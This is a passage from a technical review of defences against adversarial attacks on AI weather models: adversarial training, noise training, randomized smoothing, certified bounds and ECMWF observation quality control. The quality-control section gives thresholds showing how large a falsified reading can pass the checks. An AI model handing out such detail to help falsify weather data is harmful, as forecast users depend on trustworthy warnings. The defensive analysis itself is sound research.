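Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, about as much computing as an ordinary training update. Adversarial training with k search steps per update therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computing as ordinary training, or 11 times as much for ten steps. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 steps because doubling that number did not make the attack more successful. Their training needed about 101 times as many passes as ordinary training, which was feasible because their networks were small.

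Forecasting several steps ahead multiplies the work again. GenCast makes 40 noise-removing passes per forecast step, so one search step through an exact two-day forecast of four steps would take 160 passes. GenCast's ordinary training avoids this problem by using one pass at a time. Imgrund and colleagues approximated the forecast with two passes per forecast step and used 50 search steps, which makes 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 passes for a single perturbation. Adversarial training of GenCast with this attack would therefore need roughly 400 times the computing per update, or roughly 8,000 times with the exact forecast.

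Models that take only one pass per forecast step need less computation, but the search can still be long. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for inputs that would make GraphCast predict a false tropical cyclone track, with two phases of up to 1,000 search steps each. A three-day GraphCast forecast has 12 steps, so a search of that length could take 24,000 passes for one storm. The choice of error measure also matters, because an input that greatly increases the average global error does not necessarily move a storm. The program that finds cyclone tracks in a forecast follows fixed rules and provides no gradient, so Deng, Santos and colleagues had to train another network to imitate it. A developer who wanted to train GraphCast against false tracks would need something similar.

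Shorter searches avoid most of this computation but protect less. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) timed several attacks on a version of FourCastNet that it had retrained to forecast a single variable. A one-step attack took about 1 second, compared with about 150 seconds for two 500-step attacks. For near-surface temperature, the one-step attack missed the attacker's chosen forecast by a total of 21.3 in standardised units, while the two longer attacks missed by 0.6 and 0.7. Training on one-step perturbations would only double the computation for each update, but the model would train against attacks that usually fail.

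Adversarial training also takes less computing if it is used only for a final adjustment to an already trained model. Anand and Pappas (2026) did this in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, with models of electricity use and other series. If the final adjustment made up 5% of all updates and used ten search steps, training would take 0.95 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.5 times as much computing as ordinary training, instead of 11 times. ECMWF already adjusts AIFS to its operational analyses after the main training, and adversarial training could be used at that stage. The extra computing is therefore a strong objection to training a model like GenCast adversarially from the beginning, but a much weaker one to a short adjustment of a model like AIFS. Neither approach increases the computing needed to make a forecast.

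### The wrong answer for a perturbed atmosphere

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the correct forecast for a perturbed input. Mahendran and colleagues give the example of stickers and T-shirt prints that interfere with person detection in self-driving cars. Developers can add pictures of these to the training set with the correct label, because a person in a confusing T-shirt is still a person. A perturbed atmosphere has no such label, because the small change may call for a different forecast, as Mahendran and colleagues warn.

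The objective above trains the model to predict y, the weather that followed x, from the perturbed state x + δ. If A(x) is what the real atmosphere would do from state x, the correct target is A(x + δ), which differs from y by A(x + δ) − A(x). This error matters little if the atmosphere would not have responded to the perturbation. But if the perturbation would have turned a shower into a flood, the model learns not to predict the flood. The search for δ makes such cases more likely because it selects the perturbations to which the model responds most strongly, and a skilful model responds most strongly where the atmosphere does.

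Suppose two almost identical states led to 10 mm and 60 mm of rain, and the budget is large enough to turn either into the state halfway between them. Adversarial training then trains the model to forecast both 10 mm and 60 mm from the same input. A forecast of 35 mm minimizes the squared error but is wrong by 25 mm in both cases. An archive almost certainly contains no two days so alike across millions of values, so this contradiction doesn't appear in the training data. The model instead learns to forecast the same weather for all states close to an archived one, and no example in the archive corrects it.

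One argument for keeping the original target is that the defender wants to predict the actual weather, which is still y even if an attacker has changed the analysis from x to x + δ. However, the model cannot distinguish a falsified analysis of a harmless day from an accurate analysis of a dangerous one. Adversarial training treats every input as falsified, although almost all inputs are genuine.

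The other argument for keeping the same target is that every analysis already contains some error, often larger than the attacker's budget. The archive pairs each outcome y with an imperfect starting state x, so x is not exactly the state that led to y. This would justify keeping y as the target after small random changes to x. The argument is weaker for changes an attacker chooses, because ordinary analysis errors seldom match the pattern that would change tomorrow's rain the most.

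A physics-based model could provide a better target. If P is its forecast, the target for the perturbed state could be

y + P(x + δ) − P(x)

Suppose 40 mm of rain fell, and the physics-based model gives 30 mm from the original state and 55 mm from the perturbed one. The target would be 40 + (55 − 30) = 65 mm. Taking the difference removes any error that the physics-based model makes in both runs. But the perturbations change every time the AI model's weights are updated, and each new one needs another physics-based forecast. The problem of unbalanced starting states that Ueyama and colleagues described would also return. The studies of wind power and of state space models both kept the original target.

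### The wind power experiments

The clearest success of adversarial training in a field close to weather comes from a 2023 study by Heinrich and colleagues. They tested two kinds of network that use wind forecasts to predict electricity production over the next eight hours. The first kind predicts the output of a single wind farm from its recent output and a short series of wind speeds, and the researchers trained one for each of ten farms in Australia. The second predicts the output of all of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed for the five hours before the time being predicted. Each map has 100 × 85 points and comes from a physics-based model run by Deutscher Wetterdienst.

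The attacker could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 m/s. Adversarial training used only perturbed inputs. The errors below are root mean square errors as a percentage of installed capacity, averaged over the test sets.

| Network and training | Untouched inputs | Random noise | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
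| Single farms, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Single farms, adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

For the German network, adversarial training reduced the damage done by an attack from 41 percentage points to 1.6, but it raised the error on unmanipulated data from 5.24% to 6.22%. Heinrich and colleagues describe this 19% relative increase as a slight deterioration, but a weather service would be reluctant to accept it as protection against an attack nobody has yet observed. For the individual farms, the damage fell only from 2.4 to 1.75 points, and the error on unmanipulated data rose by about 3%.

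Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The adversarially trained German network has a lower average squared error than the ordinary one if attackers manipulate more than about 0.5% of all forecasts, or one in 185. For the single farms, they would have to manipulate almost half. This calculation ignores that errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. A service that fears a false forecast on the day of a hurricane might choose the robust model even if attacks are much rarer.

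Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the German network is so vulnerable because it has so many inputs. It takes in about 42,500 wind speeds, while the farm networks take in only a handful of numbers. This fits the argument that deliberately chosen changes become more harmful relative to random ones as the number of inputs grows, as does the finding that random noise made no difference to the German network. Global weather models have millions of inputs, so in this respect they are more like the German network. Adversarial training might therefore help them a lot, but the evidence that size matters is weak because the networks compared also differ in many other ways.

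The benefit of adversarial training probably also depends on how much excess sensitivity the network has. The attacker needed changes of up to three standard deviations, 20 times the budget, to push a wind farm's forecasting network onto a chosen power curve. The altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the false power forecast, as real wind producing that power would. The network was responding correctly to false data, so adversarial training had little excess sensitivity to reduce.

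For wind power, the researchers could also estimate the maximum error in the unchanged target. According to the power curve of a common German turbine, a 0.5 m/s change in wind speed changes its output by at most 10% of its rated power. The attack moved the German forecast by at least 41% of capacity, so most of that response was excessive. There is no comparable limit for rain two days ahead, which is the main reason this success may not carry over to weather models.

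The protection also extended to attacks that the network had not seen in training. Heinrich and colleagues trained it only against perturbations that increase the error in any direction, then tested it against an attacker who wants a particular false forecast. They scored robustness from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), based on both the loss of accuracy and how close the attacker came to the goal. When the attacker aimed for one of four chosen curves, such as steadily rising production, adversarial training raised the scores from at most 0.01 to between 0.69 and 0.79. When the attacker only wanted the forecast to fall within a certain range, the scores rose from at most 0.10 to between 0.46 and 0.67. Some individual attacks still succeeded. All the attacks used the same search method and the same limit on the size of the changes as the training, so the study does not show how the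 network would fare against a better method or larger changes.

### State space models

Results on other time series are much less encouraging. Anand and Pappas studied Spacetime, a state space model, which summarizes the past in a set of hidden numbers and updates them at each step with mostly linear equations. They trained it normally, then adjusted it on attacked inputs paired with the original targets.

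Their budget is unusual in allowing the attacker any change that a detector misses, rather than limiting the size of the changes directly. The detector's threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. For electricity use, for example, it allowed four or five a month. This is arguably closer to the situation of a weather centre, where the real limit on an attacker is what quality control lets through. It also means that adversarial training has to start again whenever the centre changes its checks.

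Three of the data sets have results for untouched and attacked inputs, both before and after the adjustment. The errors are mean absolute errors in each data set's own units.

| Data set | Untouched, before | Attacked, before | Untouched, after | Attacked, after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 | 0.06922 | 0.01274 | 0.06549 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
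| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

After the adjustment, the model forecast river flow better in general but was more sensitive to attacks. Its error fell by 31% on untouched inputs but by only 16% on attacked ones, so an attack did almost twice as much additional damage as before. Anand and Pappas attribute a similar improvement on electricity data to reduced overfitting, meaning that the model relied less on accidental details of its training data. Further training on unperturbed data might have helped as much, but they don't report that comparison.

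Without the defence, the attack was serious in only one of the three cases, traffic. There the defence followed the familiar pattern, reducing error under attack by 5% but raising error on untouched inputs by 6%. An attack still multiplied the error by five with the defence in place. In the births case, the attack had almost no effect with or without the defence, so it doesn't show whether the defence works.

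The study's headline figure, a reduction of up to 10% in the error under attack, comes from the electricity data and compares adversarial training limited by the detector with adversarial training limited by the size of the changes. An attack caused 0.35 units of error per unit of its own size after the detector-limited training and 0.39 after the size-limited training. There is no figure for the electricity model's error under attack before adversarial training, so the 10% does not show how much the training helped.

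In the same study, Anand and Pappas also built a simple attack that uses past data but no gradients and no access to the model. It produced larger errors than the gradient search at the centre of the method, which casts doubt on that search. On the ordinary traffic model, with a different detector, the simple attack produced an error of 0.26, almost four times the 0.069 from the gradient search. On births, it produced an error of 922, compared with 380. Anand and Pappas don't report testing the adjusted models against this attack, so a model trained only against the gradient search may still be vulnerable to much simpler attacks.

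Their theory also shows why advice from other fields does not transfer easily to weather. For a simplified linear version of the model, they prove that an attack's effect can grow exponentially with forecast length if the part that produces the forecast is unstable, meaning that it amplifies small differences from one step to the next. They recommend keeping that part stable, but a weather model cannot do this completely because differences in the real atmosphere also grow. If errors double every two days, a correct model must enlarge them by about 9% in each six-hour step.

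### Whether weather models should use it

Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training of leading weather models to be either prohibitively expensive or harmful to their skill, and leave the question to meteorologists. They don't estimate the cost. Their concern about expense is well founded for GenCast, the model they attacked, but fine-tuning a cheaper model would avoid most of it. The concern about skill is harder to dismiss. The linear example predicts a loss of skill, and the German wind network had a loss of 19%. Keeping the target unchanged when the input is altered could also make a weather model respond too weakly to real changes in its input.

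Mahendran and colleagues take a narrower position, advising developers to train on adversarial perturbations only if these expose a specific weakness, where a small change produces a vastly different forecast when it should not. This answers the target problem, since in such cases the original outcome is roughly the right target. They add that training on states close to the threshold of an extreme event might make a model more robust in general, but would take substantial computing and might reduce skill elsewhere. That suggestion fits poorly with their warning, because near such a threshold a small real difference can decide whether the event happens.

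The advice also requires a way to recognise a weakness. The best test would be to run a physics-based forecast from the perturbed state. An alternative that needs less computing would be to run other AI models from the same state and keep only the perturbations that change one model's forecast and leave the others almost unchanged. The Japanese rain case of Ueyama and colleagues suggests that some perturbations would pass this second test, but it would miss faults that the models share.

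In the *FABLE* study, Deng and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose adding their altered inputs to the training data, paired with the true model forecasts, which they say can improve robustness. They did not try this, and their tests of defences cover only anomaly detectors. If the paired forecasts are those the model makes from unaltered inputs, the proposal has the same target problem as before. The trained model could also still be vulnerable to broad, smooth patterns, because FABLE makes most of its changes in the fine detail of the input and leaves the smoothest part alone.

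On present evidence, the position of Mahendran and colleagues is the most defensible. Training a model against every perturbation within a budget would also suppress responses that occur in the real atmosphere, whereas training against demonstrated faults need not. Developers could check this with a small experiment. They could fine-tune a low-resolution global model on perturbations found by a short search, then measure its ordinary forecast skill, its error under an attack not used in training, and its response to perturbations for which a physics-based model predicts a real change in the weather. Both forecasting studies lack the third measurement, which is needed to distinguish a model that resists attacks from one that has become insensitive to its input data.

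Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers test new models against attacks like theirs and treat robustness as a goal alongside accuracy. They do not expect this to eliminate the risk, but even partial robustness could force an attacker to make larger changes, which statistical tests would be more likely to detect.

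## Training with noise, smoothing and guaranteed bounds

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every update needs a new search for a harmful perturbation. A developer can instead add random noise to the training inputs, or penalise the model for reacting strongly to any change in its input. A weather service can also leave the model as it is and average its forecasts over many noisy copies of the input, a method called randomized smoothing. Smoothing can provide a certified bound, which is a proven limit on how much any perturbation up to a given size can change the output. But for a global forecast, such a bound would also limit how the model responds to real weather.

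### Random noise in the training inputs

At each update, the program adds fresh random numbers to the input and keeps the original target. This takes no extra passes through the model. For a linear forecast w·x and independent noise e with standard deviation σ on every input, the average squared error becomes

average of (y − w·x − w·e)² = (y − w·x)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The added term is the squared distance by which random noise typically moves the forecast. Noise training therefore penalises the forecast's average sensitivity to noise, whereas adversarial training penalises the largest change an attacker can cause.

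The wind forecast for a strait, used earlier to explain adversarial training, shows the difference. The wind rises by 2 m/s per 1 hPa of pressure difference, and an attacker can change the reading at each end by 0.25 hPa. Suppose the training noise also has a standard deviation of 0.25 hPa, and the strait has either one pair of barometers or 100 pairs.

| Training | Weight | Mean squared error, untouched inputs | Mean squared error, attacked inputs |
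|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Random noise, one pair | 1.78 | 1.05 | 3.62 |
| Random noise, 100 pairs | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Adversarial, one pair or 100 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 3.20 |

With one pair of readings, training with noise gives almost half the protection of adversarial training and reduces accuracy far less. With 100 pairs, the protection disappears. The model averages the readings at each end, so the random errors cancel and training no longer reduces the weight. An attacker who shifts all the readings in the harmful direction then does as much damage as they would to a model trained without noise.

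A global model has far more inputs. In the linear model, noise must be √n times as large as the attacker's changes to penalise the most harmful pattern as much as an attack does. For the five million values of a GenCast input, that is about 2,200 times as large. If the attacker's changes are 7% of the background error, the noise would have to be about 157 times the background error. Where the background is typically wrong by 1 °C, the noise would exceed 150 °C.

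Developers of weather and climate models mostly add noise to prepare a model for its own errors, rather than for manipulated data. A model trained one step at a time gets only real states as input, but in a long forecast it has to work from its own imperfect output. *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators* (2024) uses noise to imitate those imperfections, because running the model forward during training takes much more computing. *Lazy Diffusion* (2025), on turbulent flows, matches the noise to the errors expected in a long simulation. *Beyond Resolution* (2026), which adds detail to regional climate simulations, mixes noise into the previous hour's state, leaving anything from an almost clean state to almost pure noise.

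*Beyond the Training Data* (2025) gives a useful rule for choosing how much noise to add when training its hybrid climate model. The developers start from a network trained without noise and adjust the noise after each pass through the data. They increase it as long as the fit stays within a tolerated loss, and otherwise reduce it. A weather service could use the same rule to cap the loss of skill. In *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting*, a white paper written for ECMWF, Schmidt, Akila and colleagues (2026) also note that noise can help a model generalise but too much degrades accuracy.

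*GenCast* (2023) describes adding noise to the estimate of the next state during training, but not to the two preceding states, which an attacker would alter. The noise therefore does not train the model on altered inputs.

A model's tolerance of random noise is also poor evidence that it can resist attack, as Arif and colleagues showed with deliberately chosen perturbations of FourCastNet's input. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) computes the patterns of initial error to which an AI model is most sensitive, and it might help to draw training noise from these. But the real atmosphere also amplifies some of these patterns, so the original training target would often be wrong for the perturbed input, as it is in adversarial training.

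### Limits on how fast outputs can change

The Lipschitz constant of a model is the smallest number L for which

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The length ‖x − x′‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. If L is known, a perturbation of length R can move the forecast by at most LR.

Developers can reduce sensitivity by penalising large weights or a large Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Lehmann and colleagues list Jacobian penalties among the methods that researchers outside weather forecasting use to stabilise long runs. A Jacobian penalty applies only at the training states, so it does not guarantee low sensitivity at other inputs. The simplest way to bound sensitivity for all inputs is to take the maximum factor by which each layer can amplify a change in its input and multiply these factors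 together.

A tiny network shows how loose the result can be. Suppose that the wind speed in a strait, in suitable units, equals the size of the pressure difference x, whichever way the wind blows. Two layers can compute this:

h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(−x, 0), F = h₁ + h₂ = |x|

Before the negative value is set to zero, a change of 1 in x changes the two values of the first layer by 1 and −1, which is a change of length √2. The second layer adds the two values, so it can also stretch a change by √2. Multiplying these factors gives a bound of 2, but the true constant is 1 because one of the two values is always set to zero. Chaining ten such networks raises the bound to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the final output is still |x| and the true constant is still 1.

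Weather models have many more than two layers, and Zhang and Frank (2026) note in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* that Lipschitz methods scale poorly to deep networks. These methods also require the model's weights, though a weather service has those.

Enforcing a low constant also has drawbacks. *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which a penalty on large weights made long runs more stable but one-step forecasts less accurate. The paper also warns that stabilising a model by narrowing the range of its outputs may suppress extreme weather. If a single constant applies to all states, a value high enough for a rapidly deepening storm allows much more sensitivity than is needed on a calm day.

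### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing needs no retraining. The operator chooses a noise level σ, adds independent random noise to the input many times, runs the model f from each noisy copy and averages the results. With enough copies, the average approaches

g(x) = average over e of f(x + e)

If an attacker adds a perturbation δ that is much smaller than σ, the noisy copies of x + δ cover almost the same region as the noisy copies of x. The averages of f over the two sets of copies therefore cannot differ much, however erratic f is.

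Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee of this kind for classifiers under Gaussian noise. The same mathematics applies to a yes-or-no weather event. If a share p of all possible noisy copies predicts storm-force wind, then after any perturbation of length R the share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

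where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 90%, for example, cannot fall below 78% if the perturbation is half as long as σ.

For a numerical output, Zhang and Frank derive the certified radius, the length of perturbation up to which the smoothed forecast moves by less than a tolerance t:

R = σ √ln(1 + t²/C)

C is the variance of the forecasts from the noisy copies. If these forecasts of rain over a city have a standard deviation of 20 mm and the tolerance is also 20 mm, then R = 0.83σ.

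That radius limits the total length of the perturbation across all inputs. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) converts it to a limit per value of R/√n, which is about 0.0004σ for five million inputs. In this example, covering an attack that changes every value by 7% of the background error would require noise of about 188 times that error. If the attack is only 0.25% of the background error, as the ambiguous wording of the GenCast study also allows, noise of about 7 times the background error would be enough. Aurora and SFNO, which remove strong noise, might still produce a forecast from such inputs. GraphCast and AIFS are much worse candidates because strong noise severely disturbs them.

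A certificate this broad would also restrict how the forecast responds to real weather. The 7% attack has a length of about 157 background errors. A young storm that changes 80 values at each of 100 grid points by 1.75 background errors has the same length. The certificate would therefore guarantee that adding the storm to the analysis changes the rain forecast by less than 20 mm. Covering an attacker who controls only 1% of the values is easier but would still take noise of about 19 background errors.

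#### How many runs a certificate takes

Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies of each input to certify a network that estimates age from photographs. AI systems can produce a weather forecast in under ten minutes on one computer, according to Imgrund and colleagues. At ten minutes each, 5,000 forecasts would take one computer about 35 days, so a forecasting service would need thousands of machines to finish in time. It would also be running about 100 times as many forecasts as the 51-member AIFS ensemble.

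The certificates are also not absolute guarantees, because they rest on estimates from a finite sample. Zhang and Frank tested theirs on a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. At one noise level, the successful attacks found by a search on 82 images were on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius, so the bound was conservative. But for 2 of the 100 images tested, the search found an attack inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, and it is within the failure rate they allowed.

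### What averaging does to extremes

Forecasters have long averaged forecasts from noisy inputs for reasons unrelated to security. *FourCastNet* (2022) reports that the mean of 100 forecasts from randomly perturbed inputs scored better than a single forecast at longer lead times. This is the same operation as smoothing with 100 copies, but it does not provide a certificate.

Averaging can improve the score while erasing a small storm. Suppose five noisy copies place the storm at five different grid points, with wind of 40 m/s at that point and 10 m/s elsewhere. The averaged map shows 16 m/s at all five points and no storm anywhere. Schmidt and colleagues explain that common scores reward such maps because a storm forecast slightly in the wrong place counts as an error twice, once where it was predicted and once where it occurred. Newer models that predict a range of outcomes were partly a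 response to this blurring, and smoothing their maps would bring it back.

If the program finds the highest wind in each copy before averaging, the result in this example is 40 m/s. A service should therefore smooth the quantity it needs for a warning, such as the peak wind in a region or the probability of exceeding a threshold. Even then, the noise may weaken the storm in every copy. Lizerbram and colleagues found that noise distorted the finer structures in the input while mostly preserving the large ones, and they caution that FourCastNetv2 may misrepresent the intensity and duration of extreme events.

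Averaging also fails when there are two distinct possibilities. If a hurricane will either strike the coast or turn out to sea, the mean track may run between the two and match neither. Figueiredo and colleagues instead sort the noisy forecasts into clusters and average within each one. They tested this on a simulated drone that could pass an obstacle on either side. The unsmoothed controller crashed in 36 of 100 runs. A version that discarded outliers and averaged the rest crashed in 41, because the mean of "left" and "right" often led straight into the obstacle. The version that used clusters crashed in 10.

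In weather forecasting, clustering would keep both hurricane tracks visible. Discarding outliers seems riskier, since the outlying forecast may be the one that contains the hurricane. Figueiredo and colleagues also point out that their certificate applies only to the smoothed predictor, so the method is unsuitable when the output must match the original model's, as in physical simulations.

### The 2026 test on vehicle paths

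*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothing against deliberate attacks on programs that predict where a car will go. The tests used two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two data sets, one from a driving simulator and one from German roundabouts. An attacker with white-box access could alter the car's recorded path by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m, as long as a real car could have driven the altered path. The defence averaged 20 noisy copies.

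The researchers added noise either to the car's positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration. For each predictor, the table shows the setting that helped under every attack, which was 0.25 m of noise on positions for Trajectron++ and roughly equivalent noise on control inputs for ADAPT. Errors are average distances in metres between predicted and actual positions, without and with smoothing.

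| Data and predictor | Untouched | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, Trajectron++ | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| Simulator, ADAPT | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| Roundabouts, Trajectron++ | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| Roundabouts, ADAPT | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error by anywhere from almost nothing to more than two thirds. Schumann and colleagues conclude that it reduces accuracy on untouched data only marginally at most, but it nearly tripled the error there for Trajectron++ on the roundabouts. They also used the same results to identify which settings helped, so a system in use would probably do somewhat worse. Poor settings increased the error, as when strong noise on the control inputs raised it from 4.99 to 10.60 m for Trajectron++ under the weakest roundabout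 attack.

Training with noise as well as smoothing had mixed results. On the roundabouts, with the weakest control noise and under the strongest attack, it cut the error of Trajectron++ from 4.88 to 1.10 m but raised that of ADAPT from 0.57 to 0.69 m.

The attacks were probably not the strongest possible. For the smoothed ADAPT predictor on simulator data, the 1 m attack caused an error of 1.43 m and the 0.5 m attack an error of 1.56 m. An attacker allowed 1 m could have used the 0.5 m attack, so the 1 m attack was not the strongest available. An attacker who optimises against the average of the noisy copies might cause larger errors than those in the table.

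Two lessons probably apply to weather models. The right noise depends on the model, and noise that respects the physics can work much better than noise that does not. For the atmosphere, such noise would keep wind, pressure and temperature in balance. The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over. In the follow-up by Figueiredo and colleagues, 18 numbers describe a car's past movement in the same simulator data, and the forecast covers two seconds. With 18 inputs, a chosen perturbation in the linear model has about 4 times the effect of random noise of the same size, compared with about 2,200 times for GenCast. Schumann and colleagues did not test a certificate either, and leave open whether the known guarantees would be tight enough to be useful.

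### Certified bounds over several days

Schmidt and colleagues argue that keeping a model's output stable within a fixed radius is a poor aim for weather, where small changes in the input are expected to grow.

Multiplying the bounds for single steps soon gives a bound too loose to be useful. For example, typical errors might double every two days, while a proof can only show that no six-hour step more than doubles an error. Over the eight steps in two days, the proven bound would then allow errors to grow 256-fold.

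| Lead time | Typical true growth | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.09 times | 2 times |
| 2 days | 2 times | 256 times |
| 5 days | 5.7 times | about 1 million times |
| 10 days | 32 times | about 1 trillion times |

An initial change of 0.07 °C would typically grow to 0.14 °C in two days, while the bound would allow it to reach 18 °C. Better proofs could narrow this gap but not close it, because a valid bound for an accurate model has to cover the fastest-growing pattern in the real atmosphere, which grows faster than the typical error.

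Smoothing avoids the multiplication because it treats the whole forecast as a single function, but its guarantee weakens as the variance C grows. As lead time increases, the noisy copies drift into different weather and their forecasts spread out. With a tolerance of 10 mm of rain, the certified radius is 1.27σ when the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 mm, but only 0.47σ when the standard deviation is 20 mm. The average of the forecasts also approaches the normal rainfall for the season. An attacker can hardly change that average, but it is no longer useful as a forecast.

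Imgrund and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifiably robust weather models were not yet available, and concluded that services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. Literature searches in early December 2026 found no such models published since. The lack of a certificate is a weak argument for delay, because a model certified against their attack over the whole globe might have to ignore real storms. Certificates look more feasible for forecasts a few hours ahead, because errors have less time to grow, or for small networks that turn a finished forecast into a local figure such as the output of one wind farm, because an attacker has few inputs to combine.

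## Quality control of individual observations

Without certified models, a weather service has to rely partly on catching false data before they reach the model. It already checks every observation it receives. Engineers designed these checks to catch broken sensors, wrong units and garbled messages. The checks limit the damage one bad value can do, but they offer much less protection against small changes spread over many values.

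### Checks that need no forecast

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the checks in the version of the centre's physics-based system that went into operation on 12 May 2026. The first programs look at each report on its own. They check that its format, position, date and time make sense, and they compare satellite data with climatological limits, the range of values that occur in nature. They also drop any quantity not on a list of expected ones. If the coordinates in a station's report differ from the WMO's register by more than 0.1 degrees, or the height by more than 5 m, the system uses the registered values.

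Some rules can be written only after meteorologists have found a specific fault. For example, certain reports from Boeing 787 aircraft give the wrong direction for southerly winds, so the system reverses the north–south component when the reversed value fits the forecast much better. The climatological limits are more general, but they have to accept the most extreme real weather, so they also accept most false values. HIRLAM, a consortium of European weather services, documents a similar sequence of checks for its regional forecasting system.

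Only about a tenth of the data remain after screening, mainly because the system keeps just 10–20% of satellite radiance reports after removing cloudy scenes and thinning dense data. An attacker therefore cannot be sure that a particular altered value will enter the analysis. Rejections are also so common that a rejected observation is no sign of an attack.

### The background check

The main test compares an observation with the background forecast. The system rejects the observation y if

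|y − H(x_b)| > k √(σ_o² + σ_b²)

Here x_b is the background, and H converts it into the quantity the instrument measures, at the same place and time. The observation and the background have typical errors σ_o and σ_b, and the square root is their combined standard error. ECMWF's published general table sets k to 5 for temperature, wind and humidity, and to 6 for surface pressure.

For example, the data assimilation part of ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* gives operational figures for snow depth: a background error of 3 cm, a station report error of 4 cm, and k = 5. The combined standard error is √(9 + 16) = 5 cm, so a report passes if it is within 25 cm of the background. If the ground is bare and the background is correct, a false report of 25 cm of snow passes. With no other reports nearby, the analysis gives this one a weight of 9/25 and adds 9 cm of snow. A further rule cancels any increase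 above 16 cm at 0 °C, and this limit shrinks by 1.6 cm for every degree of warmth. The false snow would therefore remain at 0 °C but be cancelled at 5 °C, where the limit is 8 cm.

In the temperature example from the first section, the background was 15.0 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and the station had a typical error of 2 °C. The combined standard error is √5 ≈ 2.24 °C, so with k = 5, any station report between 3.8 and 26.2 °C passes the check.

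The tolerance also changes with the weather. For most quantities, ECMWF estimates the background error from the spread of an ensemble, so the limits widen when the forecast is uncertain. If σ_b in the example rose from 1 to 3 °C, the largest false reading that could pass would rise from 11 to 18 °C. The limits are therefore wider in uncertain situations, such as a developing storm, when a false value could also change a warning.

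ECMWF checks some satellite data less strictly. For infrared instruments that measure at very many wavelengths, it sets the background error to 3 K, which it describes as a severe overestimate for most of the spectrum. It calls the resulting check "very loose", though separate tests for cloud still remove many of these values. ECMWF applies no background check to data from scatterometers, which are satellite radars that measure wind over the sea. It only requires that neither the measured wind nor the forecast wind exceed 35 m/s.

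### Doubtful values and their neighbours

ECMWF loosened many of its quality-control limits in 2009 because strict ones removed correct readings of storms. Tavolato and Isaksen (2010), in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, give the example of storm Martin, which hit France on 27 December 1999. The reanalysis in use when they wrote had rejected most pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. A hand analysis showed that all the French readings were correct. The check had rejected readings because they differed from the forecast, which was wrong.

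The 2009 change raised the limit from about 5 to about 15 standard errors for most data from stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. In its current example for surface stations, ECMWF rejects reports only beyond 18 standard errors. It keeps separate limits for data with and without the newer method, and the general table with k = 5 probably applies to data without it.

The looser limits are safe against ordinary faults because the system now reduces the weight of doubtful values during assimilation. In the basic method, the penalty for missing an observation grows with the square of the difference, so a wildly wrong value pulls hard on the estimate. The Huber norm keeps the square for small differences but lets the penalty grow only in proportion to large ones:

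ρ(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ c, and c|z| − c²/2 if |z| > c

In this formula, z is the difference between the observation and the current estimate, divided by the observation error, and c is the point at which the penalty changes form. Beyond c, a larger error does not increase the observation's influence on the estimate. The table shows the results of both methods for the temperature example, using c = 2 for illustration and assuming the true temperature equals the background.

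| Amount added to the reading | In standard errors | Rise in the estimate, k = 5, basic method | Rise in the estimate, k = 18, Huber norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.4 | 0.2 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 5 °C | 2.2 | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 10 °C | 4.5 | 2.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 20 °C | 8.9 | rejected | 1.0 °C |
| 45 °C | 20.1 | rejected | rejected |

The newer method accepts much larger false readings but limits how much each one can change the estimate. In this example, one station can raise the estimate by at most 1.0 °C, compared with 2.2 °C under the older check.

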